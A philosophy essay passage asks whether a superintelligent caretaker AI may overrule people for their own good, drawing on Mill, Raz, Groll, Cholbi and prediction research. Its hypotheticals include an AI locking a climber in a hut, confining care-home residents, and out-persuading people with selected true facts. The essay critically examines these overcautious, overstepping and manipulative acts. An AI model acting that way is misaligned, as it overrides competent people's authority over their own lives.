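Mill gives the classic statement of this reason in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*. He writes that the most ordinary person has means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances "immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by any one else". Anyone who overrules that person has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false. Even if they are true, they are as likely as not to be "misapplied to individual cases" by people who see the case only from outside.

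For example, the ninety-year-old has fallen twice on her stairs, and people her age who have fallen twice presumably often fall again. But if she tripped both times on a loose carpet that her son has since nailed down, she knows this and her carers may not.

Mill also doubts the motives of the people who interfere. He thinks that unless they are strongly attached to a man, they care far less about his wellbeing than he does. In his view, a public that interferes is often only imposing its tastes, and his examples include a Muslim majority that forbids everyone pork and the Puritans who suppressed music and the theatre. For Mill, the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct is that "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

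Not much of this applies to a caretaker AI. It aims at people's welfare by definition, and presumably has no objection to what they eat. Instead of relying on general presumptions, it could take account of the carpet and of the morning dizziness caused by the woman's new tablets, which she may never have connected with her falls. Mill admits that it is easy to imagine an ideal public that leaves people free in all uncertain matters and forbids only what universal experience has condemned. He objects that nobody has ever seen such a public, but a superintelligence might be the first to act this way.

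If a carer can predict outcomes far better than we can, Mill's claim that each person knows her own circumstances best no longer holds. But he made the same claim about feelings, and a carer can know what will happen to someone without knowing how much it matters to her. Mill also argued that constraint is a greater evil than the mistakes it prevents, and that argument doesn't depend on who knows more.

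### Odds and weights

Suppose a woman values a trip at 50, on whatever scale she uses to compare good things with bad, and the trip has a 10 per cent chance of injuring her. If she gives the injury a weight of 400, its expected harm is 0.1 × 400 = 40, so the trip is worth taking, with a net value of 50 − 40 = +10. Her neighbour values the trip equally and faces the same risk, but he is a pianist and gives the injury a weight of 600. His expected harm is 60, so the trip's net value for him is 50 − 60 = −10 and he should stay at home.

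Even an AI that knows the 10 per cent perfectly can't tell from that which of them should go. The answer changes at a weight of 500, and facts about the weather or the roads don't show whether a person's own weighting is above or below that.

Accurate odds are still worth having. If the pianist believes the chance of injury is only 2 per cent, he will expect to gain 50 − 12 = 38 and take a trip that is bad for him by his own standards. The correct figure would keep him at home. The woman might start with the same false belief, learn the correct figure and still be right to go. If an AI banned the trip, it would be right about him but would wrongly keep her at home.

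Weights don't always matter this much. "Ten per cent" describes a group of trips that look alike to whoever is making the prediction. If the AI could tell which trip in every ten would end in injury, the chance of injury on each trip would be either 0 or 1. Both neighbours would then go on the nine safe trips and skip the other, because 50 is less than both 400 and 600. Near-perfect prediction would therefore remove much of the disagreement between a carer and the people in its care.

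Some of the case for letting people take risks would remain even if a carer could predict outcomes with certainty. A climber may think a summit is worth losing a toe to frostbite, even if she knows she will lose it. A few people want the uncertainty itself, and would find a mountain less interesting if they knew how the day would end. But in general, how much the weight people themselves give to each outcome matters depends on how close to certainty a predictor can get, and there is some evidence about that.

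### How predictable are individual lives?

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, describes the best-known attempt to measure how predictable life outcomes are, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave 160 teams interview data on 4,242 American families, with up to 12,942 pieces of information about each, covering the period from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had lost its home. The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone.

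The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. The teams used many different techniques, but their predictions were closer to each other than the best of them were to the actual outcomes. They also tended to fail on the same families. For eviction, the errors were large for the families who lost their homes, the ones a protective carer would most want to find.

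Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable, the elaborate procedure typically did little better than a simple one. The results are preliminary because they come from half of the sample, and the researchers used only standard methods that were available when they began.

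Health is somewhat easier to predict. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, adapted the design behind chatbots to predict diagnoses instead of words. They trained their model, Delphi-2M, on the medical histories of about 400,000 people in Britain and also tested it on 1.9 million Danes. It covers more than 1,000 diseases. Given two people of the same sex and similar age, one of whom is about to get a particular disease, the model gives that person the higher risk about 76 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For diagnoses ten years ahead, the figure is 70 per cent.

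The researchers also had Delphi-2M simulate individual people's health after the age of sixty. In the first simulated year, 17 per cent of its diagnoses were correct, and after twenty years fewer than 14 per cent were. Predictions from age and sex alone would have been correct 12 or 13 per cent of the time. But the rates Delphi-2M predicted closely matched the number of cases that occurred. It is therefore much better at predicting that 10 per cent of people with a certain history will fall ill than at predicting which of them will, so the patient is in about the same position as the woman with her trip.

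More intimate measurements may improve prediction. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) presents a model trained on 667 kinds of measurement from over 15,000 people, including sleep, gut bacteria and continuous blood sugar readings. The model improved prediction for 27 of 30 disease and mortality outcomes and beat established clinical risk scores in every comparison. However, *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review, warns that many studies test their models only at fixed time horizons, so a better score may come from a better way of combining a patient's data rather than from modelling how the disease develops.

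The most informative study for this question, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), reports on a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams used a survey of 1,382 people, and a smaller group could use official records covering about six million. The best model based on the records found 64 per cent of the people who had a child, but only 55 per cent of the people it picked had one. The best survey model found 66 per cent, and 91 per cent of its picks were right.

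Sivak and colleagues then estimated how well anyone could have predicted births. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck. Luck determined things such as the month of conception, whether a pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. They used a score that accounts for both missed births and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. The best possible survey model scored between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76, so there was room for improvement, but luck would still prevent a perfect score. The simulation treats as luck some differences in fertility that a doctor could measure, so the limit would presumably be higher for a carer that could examine everybody's body.

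None of these models is close to a superintelligence. But in both competitions, very different methods topped out at about the same accuracy, which suggests that they were limited more by the information available than by a lack of intelligence. A far more intelligent system given the same questionnaires might not predict much better.

A caretaker AI would have other sources of information. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge partly to the long gap between the data and the outcomes, when unrecorded chance events happened. An AI watching an old woman on the landing would be predicting the next ten seconds rather than the next six years. It could well be excellent at predicting falls and capsized boats if it watched people closely enough, which they might dislike. It seems likely to be much worse at predicting whether a marriage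 will be happy or an unpromising career will turn out well. If it kept people out of such marriages or careers for their own good, Mill's complaint about misapplied presumptions would still partly apply.

### Could the AI predict the weights as well?

The Dutch competition also comes closest to providing evidence about predicting what people want. The survey asked respondents whether and when they intended to have children. A model that used only their answers scored 0.64, better than 62 per cent of the models researchers submitted. Two of the leading models did substantially worse when Sivak and colleagues retrained them without these answers, and no combination of the other variables made up for the loss. The official records contained decades of data about people's jobs, homes and families, but not about what they wanted. For the same people, the best model built on those records made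 larger errors than the best survey model.

Intending to have a child is different from deciding how much weight to give a risk, and people can partly make their own intentions come true. But the result supports Mill on one point: people have information about their own wishes that is hard to find elsewhere. This support is limited, because a carer can get that information by asking.

A superintelligence could learn a person's weights by asking her, or by watching what she avoids and what she puts up with. Suppose it correctly predicts that the woman with the trip gives the injury a weight of 400. If it uses her weight, it will find that the trip is worth +10 to her and leave her alone. An AI that predicts people's preferences and acts on them would hardly ever have a reason to stop somebody who is well informed, because it would be predicting the choice she is about to make. If it does stop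 her, it has replaced her weight of 400 with 600, and no degree of predictive accuracy justifies that.

The AI might reply that it is using the weight she herself will later give to an injury. It predicts that if she is injured she will wish she had stayed at home. But almost everyone who loses a reasonable bet wishes they hadn't made it, and that doesn't make the bet unreasonable. Her weight could also fall later, since people who get used to an injury sometimes find it less terrible than they had feared. If the AI predicts that her weight will be 600 in the week after the accident and 300 five years later, it still has to decide, rather than predict, which of these counts.

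A predicted preference can sometimes replace a choice. If a patient is unconscious, the best available guess about what she would want is much better than nothing. But if an AI could predict every vote in an election, few people would agree to cancel the election and use the predictions. Bromwich and Millum's account of competence implies that the woman takes responsibility for the trip when she chooses it. She doesn't take responsibility if the AI only predicts that she would choose it. She may also not settle how much weight to give the trip and its risks until she has to decide. In that case, the AI would be predicting the result of thinking she no longer had to do.

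In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have got humans to serve their interests, as people hope to get a superintelligent AI to serve humanity's. He tells the story through short memoirs by the humans. In the last one, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. The Council was divided, but it decided that some of them would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so a spaceship engineer is building them the means to do it.

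Conitzer doubts that there is always a fact about what the ants would prefer for the Council to discover, because ants that could understand the option would have to be different from what they are. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would mostly be following its own view of what is good for ants. This is less of a problem for ordinary risks such as stairs, because people do have preferences about them, and those preferences are easy to find out.

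He also considers an AI that far surpasses people in every intellectual respect but doesn't know what it is like to be human, much as a brilliant colour scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room doesn't know what it is like to see red. He offers this only as a possibility. In that case, Mill's claim about feelings would apply even to a superintelligence. The AI might still predict people's choices fairly well, as a man can predict which wine his wife will order without having tasted it, but it would depend on people to tell it how much things mattered to them.

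### Prediction can reduce restriction

A carer that predicts better might let people do more, even though prediction has so far mostly seemed to give the AI more reasons to interfere. In human care, bad prediction is a major cause of overprotection.

Suppose that 100 residents of a care home want to go for a walk on an icy morning, and that 10 of them would fall. The staff can't tell which 10, so they lock the door, which also keeps in the 90 who would not have fallen. Now suppose the home has a predictor that flags 90 per cent of those who would fall (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of those who would not (its specificity). It would flag 9 of the 10 who would fall and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other 90, or 4.5 people, for a total of about 14.

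If the staff stop only those 14, about 86 people get their walk, and one of them falls and breaks a wrist. That person might still have a complaint, but most of the residents no longer do. Much of what Perske objected to in institutions was blanket restriction, and that part of his case is much weaker against a carer who predicts well.

The improvement is smaller for rare dangers. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 residents would fall. The same predictor identifies 9 of them, but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50 people. A carer acting on these predictions would needlessly stop between five and six people for every fall it prevented. Specificity would have to rise from 95 per cent to about 99.5 to restore the earlier proportion. The worst harms are mostly rare, so a carer must be extraordinarily accurate to prevent deaths without confining large numbers of people who were in no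 danger. A superintelligence might be that accurate, at least over short periods.

### Why not just warn them?

Even if the AI is that accurate, it isn't obvious why it should stop the 14 residents. It could tell each of them that she has about a two in three chance of falling, then let her weigh that against her own reasons for going. One woman might stay in to finish a jigsaw, while another might go because her sister is dying in the house across the road. If the AI stops all 14, it has in effect decided that nobody's reason for a walk could be worth that risk.

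In *On Liberty*, Mill lets other people advise and warn a man, and even force their advice on his attention, so long as he is the final judge. Better prediction should make warnings easier to give. In Mill's example, an officer may seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge only because there is no time to warn him, and an AI that saw the danger a day ahead would usually have time. An early warning also gives a person options besides going or staying, such as borrowing a stick or walking arm in arm with a friend. Residents who can't use a warning, for instance because of advanced dementia, would need different help, which might just be company on the walk.

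One serious difficulty with this reply is that some dangers may be too complicated to explain. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, the humans are allowed only to inform the ants, not to act for them. They eventually become quite good at telling the ants where food and predators are, though the ants can't always avoid a predator they know about. But the humans can't explain infectious disease to the ants, so when a fungus strikes, the ants are helpless even though the humans understand it perfectly well.

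Unlike ants, people can use a warning without following the reasoning behind it, just as the climber can use the AI's figure of one in fifty without being able to check it. "If you go into that valley you will probably die" can be enough. Conitzer considers the view that, with enough effort and help, people could still usefully weigh in on a superintelligence's decisions. He finds it hard to be confident of this, and mentions that after a century physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. But people don't need to understand why the valley is dangerous to act on the warning, as long as they have a reason to believe the AI. Normally that reason would be its record, and people would have to be able to see how often its past warnings had turned out to be true.

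The other difficulty is that a very persuasive adviser may steer people while it informs them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

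The AI systems moved people's opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and had been paid to research them. In the fourth experiment, an AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

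The AI's method of persuasion matters most for the reply about warnings. In the opinion experiments, the researchers had instructed the systems to persuade by providing information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how far it would move people. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants were hardly any more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. An honest AI would leave out false claims, but a rule that it must only inform people would still let it choose which true ones to include. To keep the residents indoors, it could give each of them three dozen true facts about hip fractures.

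These were strangers discussing public policy, and a person presumably knows more about how well she can walk than about most government proposals. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). Its effect on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and it had no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. This is not very reassuring in the case of the walk, because the AI would only have to keep a resident persuaded until dark, and it could talk to her again the next day. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations make the effects last.

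This kind of persuasion does not need a superintelligence. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes earlier work with nearly 77,000 participants, which found that developers can tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest ones.

A rule that the AI must give the odds briefly, answer questions and then stop might remove much of its persuasive advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI in their experiments write messages of human length at human speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. But it would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, and a superintelligence might find techniques that don't depend on length.

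The example of the trip suggests a way to check whether the AI is only warning people. After an honest warning about the 10 per cent risk, we would expect the pianist to stay at home and the woman to go, because they care about different things. If everyone the AI warns stays at home, whatever they care about, then either the danger is one that nobody would accept or the AI is doing more than warning them.

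### The harm that never happens

A carer that always intervenes has a further problem, which better prediction doesn't solve. It never observes whether the harm would have happened.

Suppose the home follows its predictor every morning, stops the 14 residents it flags and lets the other 86 out, and each morning one person falls. It may be that 10 residents would have fallen and the predictor caught 9 of them, in which case the home is preventing nine falls a day. But a physiotherapist may have been working with the residents since the home installed the system, so that now only one of them would fall, and the predictor misses that one. The home would then be confining 14 people for no benefit. The record would be the same in both cases, so neither the staff nor the predictor could tell from it which was true.

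A mistaken prediction can come true because people act on it. If a woman stays indoors all winter because her carer wrongly predicted that she was likely to fall, she will lose some leg strength, and by spring she may be likely to fall.

Some dangers don't raise this problem, because they can be observed even when no one is exposed to them. An unsafe bridge may collapse with nobody on it, and an AI that forbids sailing because of a storm can point to the storm. The problem arises when the outcome depends on the person's own skill, strength or luck, as it does with the walk, the climb and the unpromising career. People who talk about the dignity of risk mostly have these cases in mind.

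The same problem is milder with human carers because they are inconsistent. Residents sometimes slip out unnoticed, and staff learn something when those residents come back unhurt. In Perske's American institution, staff found out what the teenagers could do only after letting Ray and Elmer join the search. A carer that caught everyone who tried to slip out would not learn this way, and the more people trusted its predictions, the less evidence they would have that the predictions were right.

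The AI could test its predictions by letting some flagged residents, chosen at random, go for a walk. If it let one in ten go each morning, about 14 flagged residents would have walked after ten days. About nine of them would have fallen if the predictor was still accurate, and none if the physiotherapist had made it obsolete. The test would quickly show whether the predictor still worked, but it could lead to up to nine falls, and the residents might reasonably object to a lottery.

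If a carer warns people instead of stopping them, some will always ignore the warning, and what happens to them shows roughly how accurate the warnings are. This evidence is imperfect, because people who ignore a warning about falling may be steadier on their feet than those who heed it, or may take more care after hearing the odds. It is still far better than none, so even a carer that values only welfare, and not dignity, has a reason to let people take some risks against its advice. This is a good reason to allow the risk of a sprained wrist but a weaker one to allow the risk of death, because testing the prediction could do much more harm. A benevolent AI might refuse to allow that harm, but it would then be relying on its predictions in cases where no one, including the AI, could check them.

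## If the AI is right, does that entitle it to overrule us?

We can easily object to a carer who makes mistakes. To see whether an overprotective AI could do wrong even without being mistaken, suppose it is right about both the odds and what is good for the person.

A fit forty-year-old woman wants to climb a difficult north face alone. She has no dependants, and only a drone would come to rescue her, so she endangers nobody else. The AI tells her that the route has a one in fifty chance of killing her, and she believes it. On her own scale, the climb is worth 300 and her death would be a loss of 10,000. The expected loss is therefore 0.02 × 10,000 = 200, and the climb's net value is 300 − 200 = 100. But the AI has noticed that she always expects more from a summit than she gets. It correctly predicts that this climb will be worth only 120 to her, so its net value is 120 − 200 = −80. The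 AI tells her this too. She thinks it over, decides that this mountain is different, and prepares to leave.

The AI isn't imposing its own tastes, because it has used her weights. She is making a mistake by her own standards, of a kind that competent adults often make. The AI then locks her in the mountain hut until winter closes the route.

### When the low opinion is accurate

Several philosophers think that paternalism insults people, apart from any harm it does them. Seana Shiffrin gives an influential version of this view in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). On her definition, which Groll (2018) quotes in full in *Paternalism and Rights*, a paternalist aims to affect a person or her sphere of legitimate agency. He substitutes his own judgment or agency for hers in matters that concern her interests or are legitimately hers to control, and he does so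 because he regards his judgment or agency as in some way superior.

The locked door meets all four conditions. The last requires only that the AI regard its judgment as superior, so Shiffrin's account applies whether or not the AI is correct. This seems reasonable, since a man who repaints his neighbour's kitchen while she is on holiday has intruded even if he has much better taste. The definition also covers more than safety. If the climber wrote a book about the mountain and the AI rewrote it without asking because its prose was better, that would be the same kind of intrusion.

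The weakness in Shiffrin's account is its assumption that the climb is the climber's own business. She acknowledges that a full theory of paternalism needs an account of autonomy rights, meaning the matters a person controls just by being an agent. Someone who thinks important decisions belong to whoever makes them best will reject the assumption, and her definition of paternalism gives him no reason to accept it.

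Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), puts more emphasis on what the paternalist thinks of the person. He thinks that someone who acts paternalistically towards a sane adult treats him as if, at least for the moment, he lacked the reasoning, willpower or emotional control to pursue his own good rationally. To Quong, this diminishes the person's moral status as a free and equal citizen. Often the paternalist also wrongs him by seeing a weakness in him that she does not see in herself. Quong calls paternalism presumptively wrong, so a large enough benefit could still justify it.

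The AI's being right is a bigger problem for this account. If a low opinion of someone's judgment is true and well supported, it is hard to see how acting on it denies their moral status. Equal moral status shouldn't depend on equal ability, since people's abilities are not equal. So an accurate report that someone reasons badly about summits doesn't lower their status, just as a teacher can give a student a low mark without denying that they are moral equals. The AI also needn't think that the climber lacks any ability, only that she has used a perfectly good one badly this week.

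Being overruled is insulting partly because a peer has set himself above you, and that part of the insult also fades when an AI does it. People resent a friend who hides their wine and then pours himself a glass, because he faces the same temptation but exempts himself. The AI has never had to decide whether to climb a mountain, so it would be odd for the woman to feel that it had set itself above her as a fellow mountaineer.

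Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, objects that Quong's account makes impossible demands on us if paternalism is a wrong and we have a duty to reduce the wrongs in the world. A related difficulty is that the wrong can't lie only in the AI's opinion of the climber. An AI that only warned her would have the same opinion of her as one that locked her in, but most people would find only the warning acceptable.

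Deciding for someone does not always express disrespect. *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making and Expressive Respect* argues that deciding for people with lifelong severe or profound cognitive disabilities often shows them more respect than supporting them in deciding, the approach disability advocates prefer. If that is right, whether deciding for someone is disrespectful depends partly on her abilities. The climber can still object, because the AI knows she is able to decide about a mountain.

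Cholbi (2016) suggests in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that paternalism can insult people even when the paternalist isn't mistaken. He thinks it insults them because it intrudes on their rational agency, rather than intruding because it insults them. It still intrudes on their agency when the paternalist is well informed.

### Letting her go because she wants to

Now suppose the AI recalculates. Locking the climber in would upset her badly, and the AI puts this harm at 150. The climb would do her a harm of only 80, so she is better off going, and the AI opens the door. It lets her climb because she wants to, and by its own measure it has not overprotected her.

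Groll (2012) explains in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* why she might still be angry. He describes Bob, a competent patient who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands the operation and refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl needs the same tube and refuses it just as firmly, but he is confused about where he is, believes in conspiracies involving his doctor, and has never been competent to make such decisions. The person who decides on Carl's behalf might still decide against the tube, because the distress of having it forced on him would outweigh the benefit.

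Both men get what they want because they want it. But Groll calls Carl's will "substantially decisive", meaning it counts as part of his good and, in this case, has enough weight to settle the matter. Bob's will is "structurally decisive", meaning it removes the question of his good from his doctor's deliberations. Groll imagines Bob replying "It was not your decision to make!" to a doctor who weighs his refusal together with his other interests, finds that it tips the balance, and announces that she has decided against surgery.

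The AI that opens the door treats the climber the way Carl's representative treats Carl. On Groll's account, people could complain even about a caretaker AI that weighed everything correctly, including their frustration, because everything they did would depend on its permission. This objection is close to the complaint of domination.

Groll also explains why knowledge doesn't produce this kind of authority. The weight of an expert's word depends on how likely it is to be true, so nobody can sensibly say "I know your claim is false, but your making it gives me a reason to believe it." Bob's doctor, however, can say "I know that doing as you ask will do you no good, but your asking gives me a reason to do it." A superintelligence could have almost unlimited authority of the expert's kind without taking away any of Bob's.

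This leaves open why competent people should have such authority when they use it badly. Groll compares two company owners. Eleanor surveys her employees about banning trans fats from the cafeteria, finds them unanimously opposed, and imposes the ban anyway for the employees' own good. Zella bans trans fats because her employees petitioned for it and she agrees with them. Groll thinks Eleanor acts wrongly and Zella doesn't, although neither regards the employees' will as binding. He suggests the difference is that Eleanor acts partly because she expects her employees to use poor judgment. He admits that this expectation is often justified, yet most people still think the interference is wrong. He calls the question of why it is wrong "a hard question" and defers it.

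A superintelligence would make his question harder. Groll distinguishes Bob, who has a capacity for sound judgment but doesn't exercise it, from Carl, who lacks the capacity. If sound judgment means judging as well as a superintelligence does, the climber lacks the capacity too, so she would be in Carl's position and have no complaint about being overruled. To avoid this result, one has to reject the relative view of competence, as Bromwich and Millum do when they base the claim against paternalism on responsibility. The climber can take responsibility for her choice however clever the AI is.

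### Three ways to stop a climb

Cholbi divides the practical reasoning that a paternalist interferes with into three powers. A person must be able to see an option as at all worth choosing (recognition), choose among the options she sees (discrimination), and carry out her choice (satisfaction). His example is a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult son to drink. She could try to keep him from learning anything about alcohol's attractions, exaggerate its dangers, or, if he has already decided to abstain, hide that a heavy-drinking friend has called to invite him out.

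He ranks these from worst to least bad. Keeping the son ignorant determines which plans he can consider, exaggerating the dangers changes which plan he makes, and concealing the invitation affects only how he carries out a plan he has made for himself. The earlier the mother interferes, the more of his identity as a reasoning agent she takes over and the less trust she shows in him.

An AI could interfere with a climber in the same ways. If she had resolved to turn back at noon but tended to forget such resolutions, it could set her watch ten minutes fast. It could falsely tell her that the risk was one in five. Or it could have removed mountaineering from the books and films of her childhood, so that it never occurred to her to climb. Cholbi regards overruling a rationally chosen end as interference with the power of discrimination, so the locked door belongs with the false risk figure in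 his ranking.

Cholbi's ranking is nearly the reverse of what a calculation of welfare would recommend. Frustration at the locked door lowers the climber's welfare by 150, whereas a woman who has never heard of mountaineering feels no such frustration. Cholbi expects paternalists to use whichever method is easiest, although he thinks a conscientious one would interfere with the least fundamental power she could while still achieving her aim. An AI that counted only how people felt would have a standing reason to interfere with more fundamental powers instead.

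Cholbi considers the objection that if a person's reasoning really is faulty, respecting it requires a sort of make-believe. He replies that reasoning is fallible by nature, so anyone who respected it only when it worked perfectly would not be respecting it at all. He borrows from the philosopher Ian Carter the idea that respect means declining to scrutinize other people's abilities, provided they have at least a minimum of ability. Cholbi compares this to a judge's duty to set aside hearsay, even though it may be true.

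By analogy, the AI may know the climber's record of disappointing summits, but it may not use that record as a reason to lock the door. It can still tell her about the record, because giving someone reasons and leaving her to consider them appeals to her judgment. But Cholbi, following George Tsai, thinks that overwhelming someone with reasons and hurrying her to a decision also fails to respect her fully.

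Cholbi agrees with Groll that a competent person's will has authority simply because it is hers, and that this authority takes precedence over her welfare. But he thinks a large enough benefit can still justify paternalism, and that the benefit can be smaller when the power interfered with is less fundamental. So he might accept the fast watch if it saved the climber's life, but he would need much more persuading about the books and films.

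### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowledge entitles someone to rule. He divides the case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, into three claims: some political decisions are better than others by standards that don't depend on anyone's vote, a few people know those standards better than the rest, and their knowledge entitles them to authority. Estlund grants the first two claims and denies the third. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician may know better than every other customer in a restaurant what they should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to order for them.

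Estlund holds that power over people needs a justification that no qualified point of view could reject. Claims of expertise usually fail this test, because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. But if a superintelligence had publicly and correctly predicted storms, recessions and heart attacks for thirty years, it might no longer be reasonable to deny that it knew best. It would still be a fallacy to infer authority from expertise alone. Nobody seriously denies that cardiologists understand hearts, yet they still need consent to operate. This leaves open whether some further premise could justify the AI's authority.

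Estlund allows that authority can sometimes arise without actual consent. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders an able-bodied passenger to help with the injured. The passenger can't escape her authority by refusing to accept it, because refusing would be wrong. A caretaker AI might acquire authority in an emergency in the same way. The climber's case is different because no injured people depend on her agreement, and she wrongs nobody by withholding it.

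Joseph Raz makes the most serious attempt to supply the missing step from being right to having authority. On the "service conception" in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), authorities exist to serve the people under them, and their directives should rest on reasons that already apply to those people. The normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will act on those reasons better by treating its directives as binding than by trying to follow the reasons themselves. Its directives replace people's own assessment instead of being added to it as one more consideration.

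Suppose that over the years the climber has to decide 100 times whether to go up or turn back. Judged by her own reasons, she would get 80 decisions right and the AI would get 98. If both are wrong in one case, they disagree 20 times, and the AI is right in 19 of them. If she follows the AI only when she agrees with it, she still gets 80 right. She gets 98 only if she also follows it when she disagrees. This is Raz's argument for treating directives as binding, and it doesn't commit the expert/boss fallacy, because it explains what the expert's authority is for.

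Raz thinks authority varies with the person and the subject. A government may have authority over most people's use of medicines but not over a pharmacologist who knows more about them than its officials do. Human governments therefore have large gaps in their authority. A superintelligence would have very few, because it would do better than almost everyone on almost every subject. On this test alone, it would have more extensive authority than any government has ever had, and nobody would need to have consented to it.

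Raz later limits this view in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), where he sets out a second condition that getting the decision right must matter more than deciding for oneself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse somewhat badly than have an expert choose well. Raz also requires that people be able to find out whether an authority is legitimate, so an AI without a record they could check would not qualify, however good its predictions were.

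The climb raises questions on both sides of his line. When she asks whether an old rope will hold her weight, only the right answer matters, and she would be foolish not to treat the AI's answer as final. But it seems to be up to her whether to spend a year of her life preparing for this mountain, and how much danger to accept for it. Part of what she wants may be to read the snow and find the way herself, in which case the AI would spoil the climb by making those decisions for her.

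Raz doesn't list such matters, so somebody has to draw the line. The AI could claim to be better than people at this too, and to have authority over which questions are theirs to decide. Raz's defenders can reply that people have strong reason to make this decision for themselves, but his two conditions don't guarantee that. Stephen Darwall's more basic objection, as Groll summarises it, is that Raz's account seems to create authority where there is none. The climber is unwise if she ignores a good adviser, but it doesn't follow that the adviser had any right to her obedience.

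Even if the AI had authority in Raz's sense, that wouldn't settle whether it may lock the door. Raz distinguishes a right to be obeyed from a right to use force. He points out that someone who locks up people with a dangerous disease may be justified without having any authority over them. Conversely, the climber could be bound to follow the AI's directive even if the AI had no right to detain her.

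### Counting the deaths

All this may seem too little to justify a death. If 1,000 people like the climber attempt the face, about 20 will die. Anyone who thinks the AI should let them climb has to accept that, and must explain to the families why treating the climbers as competent adults was worth those deaths.

Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), gives the fullest defence of coercing people for their own good. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, increase compulsory savings and limit how much people may borrow. She argues that people regularly defeat their own purposes through well-documented errors of reasoning, and that teaching and urging them to do better doesn't help enough. She doesn't think a ban insults anyone, because people in general, including legislators, do make these errors. A ban has to pass four tests: the activity must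 conflict with people's own long-term ends, the ban must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and no other measure can do the job more efficiently.

These tests allow less interference with climbers than they might seem to. Smoking usually defeats smokers' own ends, such as seeing their grandchildren grow up, whereas climbing is often one of the climber's ends. The woman in the hut is an exception because she is wrong about what the climb will be worth to her. But with frustration set at 150, locking her in does more harm than it prevents, and it fails the third test.

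The result depends heavily on that figure. If the climber were more stoical and got over disappointments in a week, it might be 30, and locking her in would then produce a gain of 50. So on a purely welfarist view, the AI would hold a stoical climber but release one who would be more upset. Many people will think the climber is entitled to leave whether or not staying would make her miserable. A welfarist can answer that disliking this result is a poor reason to let the stoical climber die.

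People who prefer gentler methods may not have a better answer. A nudge steers people without forbidding anything, for example by automatically enrolling them in a pension they can leave. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, reports that nudgers question what right coercive paternalists have to interfere, since it is people's own life and "they might well know best how to live it". He adds that if the evidence is very strong, nudgers might support bans and mandates even to protect people from their own mistakes. That position is sensible when carers are fallible, but a superintelligence would have very strong evidence about nearly everything, so the same reasoning could lead nudgers to support many bans.

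The same goes for anyone who defends Bob's right to refuse because giving patients such a right does more good than harm overall. Groll mentions this as one possible basis for the right. He also describes the view, which he associates with Feinberg and Darwall, that the right doesn't derive from any such benefit, and he doesn't choose between the two. The choice rarely matters with human doctors. But an AI that could correctly identify which refusals would turn out badly would remove much of the reason for a general rule, so people who want to keep the rule would have to say that the decision is Bob's even when nothing good comes of his making it.

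Few people need to hold this without exceptions, and neither Arneson nor Cholbi would. It would be hard to condemn the AI for holding the door shut for ten minutes if an avalanche were about to sweep the face. Keeping the climber in until winter for the sake of 80 points is much harder to justify, and a general power to decide which mountains people may climb is harder still.

### What developers tell their models

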